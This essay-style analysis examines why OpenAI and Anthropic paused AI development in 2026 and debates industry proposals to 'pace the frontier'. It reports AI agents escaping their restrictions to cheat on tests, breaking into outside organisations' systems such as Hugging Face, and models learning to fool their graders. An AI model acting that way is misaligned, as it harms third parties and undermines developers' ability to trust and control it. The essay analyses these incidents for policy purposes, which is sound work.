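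### Competing explanations for the pauses

Fear for their own lives is a poor explanation of why executives stopped this work. The agents broke into other organisations' computers, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic was in physical danger. An executive might still have seen the attacks as an early sign of a threat to his own life, because if a weak system can escape its restrictions to cheat on a test, a much stronger one might do far worse. But concern for other people would have given him the same reason to stop.

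Legal exposure and reputation fit the timing better. OpenAI's agents had acted against outsiders who could complain or sue, and lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down. Condon reports that OpenAI announced its September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The company attributed the pause to a different incident, in the training run it had stopped five days earlier. It may have wanted to limit the scandal, or may just have finished investigating both problems in the same week.

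OpenAI's safety rules also committed it to pausing a model's development at the Critical level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and breaking a published commitment would have been embarrassing. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face attack specifically. Since OpenAI wrote the rules and tested the model itself, it could have been tempted to decide that Astra fell just short of Critical. It counts in OpenAI's favour that it used the Critical label, although the label also showed customers how capable the model was.

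A company has reason to contain its models even if it cares about no one else. An agent that can break into Hugging Face might also damage its developer's systems or help someone steal the model, which would harm the company even if its staff were in no physical danger. Anthropic gave its own growing exposure to attack as one reason for its April security work.

Anthropic could also have made some of its earlier decisions for purely commercial reasons. A model that has learned to fool its graders may write code that passes its tests but doesn't work, and customers won't pay much for that. Fear of scandal explains these decisions less well, because Anthropic made them before the summer's incidents became public. But it published this detailed account of them afterwards, when it had good reason to show how careful it had been.

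According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave another reason in August. He told reporters that he felt great urgency to improve safeguards and "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He may have been worried about the public, attacks on OpenAI by other companies' models, or both.

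The best evidence of concern for safety itself would be a costly pause, while a rival carried on, over a danger that no outsider knew about, that broke no promise and that made the product no worse. None of the known pauses clearly meets all these conditions. OpenAI's suspension of its long-running model comes fairly close, because the failures happened in limited internal use. But customers would also have disliked a model that did things they had not asked for, and the company could keep developing it during the suspension.

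These events support part of Rohin Shah's optimism. He expected weaker systems to fail first and developers to correct the causes, and both companies found faults and repaired many of them. Anthropic discovered its three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, so the companies also learned from each other. But the learning was incomplete. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the upgrades OpenAI made after the first attack had proved insufficient.

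The developers could also have missed the warnings. Anthropic admitted that its tests before release had not revealed that the models were this severely misaligned with what their developers intended. Given those results, even executives who badly wanted to survive would have had no reason to stop the models. The developers learned of the danger after the models had entered other people's systems, and learning that late is acceptable only while people can recover from such failures.

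David Tan's claim that accidents do little to slow a race fits the evidence less well, since both companies slowed down for a few weeks. But besides persuading the companies that a shared catastrophe was likely, these accidents exposed each one to harms of its own, such as lost trust and possible lawsuits, which can deter a company in Tan's model. Whether the race as a whole slowed is less clear, because the companies soon resumed most of the work.

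### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Only a company with a clear lead can pause under this rule. If two companies are level and both follow it, neither will pause, however worried they are, whereas a company that is six months ahead can stop for up to six months without falling behind. The rule is still more honest than a promise that a company would abandon under pressure, and Anthropic's pauses that summer suggest that it will still stop some risky work for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals.

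In July, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI which automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress. Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed it.

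The letter was a collective step of the kind Jacob Coxon urged two months later. The signatories asked for the option to slow down in the future, but they did not ask their employers to stop anything or threaten to stop working themselves. A person could support having that option whether she thought the danger was severe or merely possible. Senior executives also signed, which suggests that signing did little harm to anyone's career.

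Anthropic said in August that pacing could mean either a single company putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, or the whole industry agreeing on a way to avoid a race to the bottom. The company said it was already doing the first, and that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the second as soon as possible.

Amodei wrote in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He pointed to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that AI was helping to improve itself. He proposed that independent evaluators get the same access as employees, that AI companies in democracies coordinate, and that countries, including authoritarian ones, eventually coordinate too. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes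 that he was not calling for a moratorium.

Amodei's competitors' replies were unusually friendly. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators as well. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though he thought the details still needed work.

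None of them promised to slow down. Evaluators may see a company's secrets and embarrass it, but their presence alone doesn't slow training, though it could make slowing down easier later. In the RAND researchers' model of repeated choices, countries may be able to sustain restraint if each can detect the other's cheating, and people working inside a rival's offices would be well placed to detect it.

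Competition law can forbid rivals to coordinate, so Amodei wanted the government to exempt agreements on the pace of AI development. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Altman as replying that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin work on safety. The two men may have had different work in mind. Companies can probably share a method for monitoring their models with much less legal risk than they can agree to delay their products.

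Some critics suspected a commercial motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objected to letting the industry police itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

An equal slowdown would help the leader. If one company is six months ahead of another and both halve their speed, the follower will need a year to reach the leader's present position, so the leader can sell the better product for twice as long. Commercial interest could therefore explain why Anthropic would want such an agreement, but not why Altman and Musk, whose companies Karpf says were behind, supported the idea. They may have been sincerely worried. They may also have expected no agreement to result, in which case they gave up nothing by supporting it.

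Such statements could still change a rival's decision if the rival believed them. In the earlier example, where a disaster meant a loss of 1,000, a developer should launch first only if she was at least 91% sure that her rival would otherwise launch. If the rival publicly called for a slower pace, she might be less sure than that. But she would also notice what the rival was building. OpenAI's newsletter *Pacing our model development* reported both the company's restraint and its part in an AI infrastructure project of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio. OpenAI could use those computers to serve customers rather than to train more dangerous models, so the project does not contradict its promise, but a nervous competitor might think it does.

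The US government had not taken up the role the employees wanted it to play. President Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information about AI dangers, but he later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot. Without a government to enforce an agreement, each company has to decide whether it trusts the others. OpenAI has said it expects to have to "hit pause" again. If either OpenAI or Anthropic pauses for several months while the other continues, outsiders will learn much more about how the pausing company weighs danger against its position in the race than they could from the pauses of 2026.
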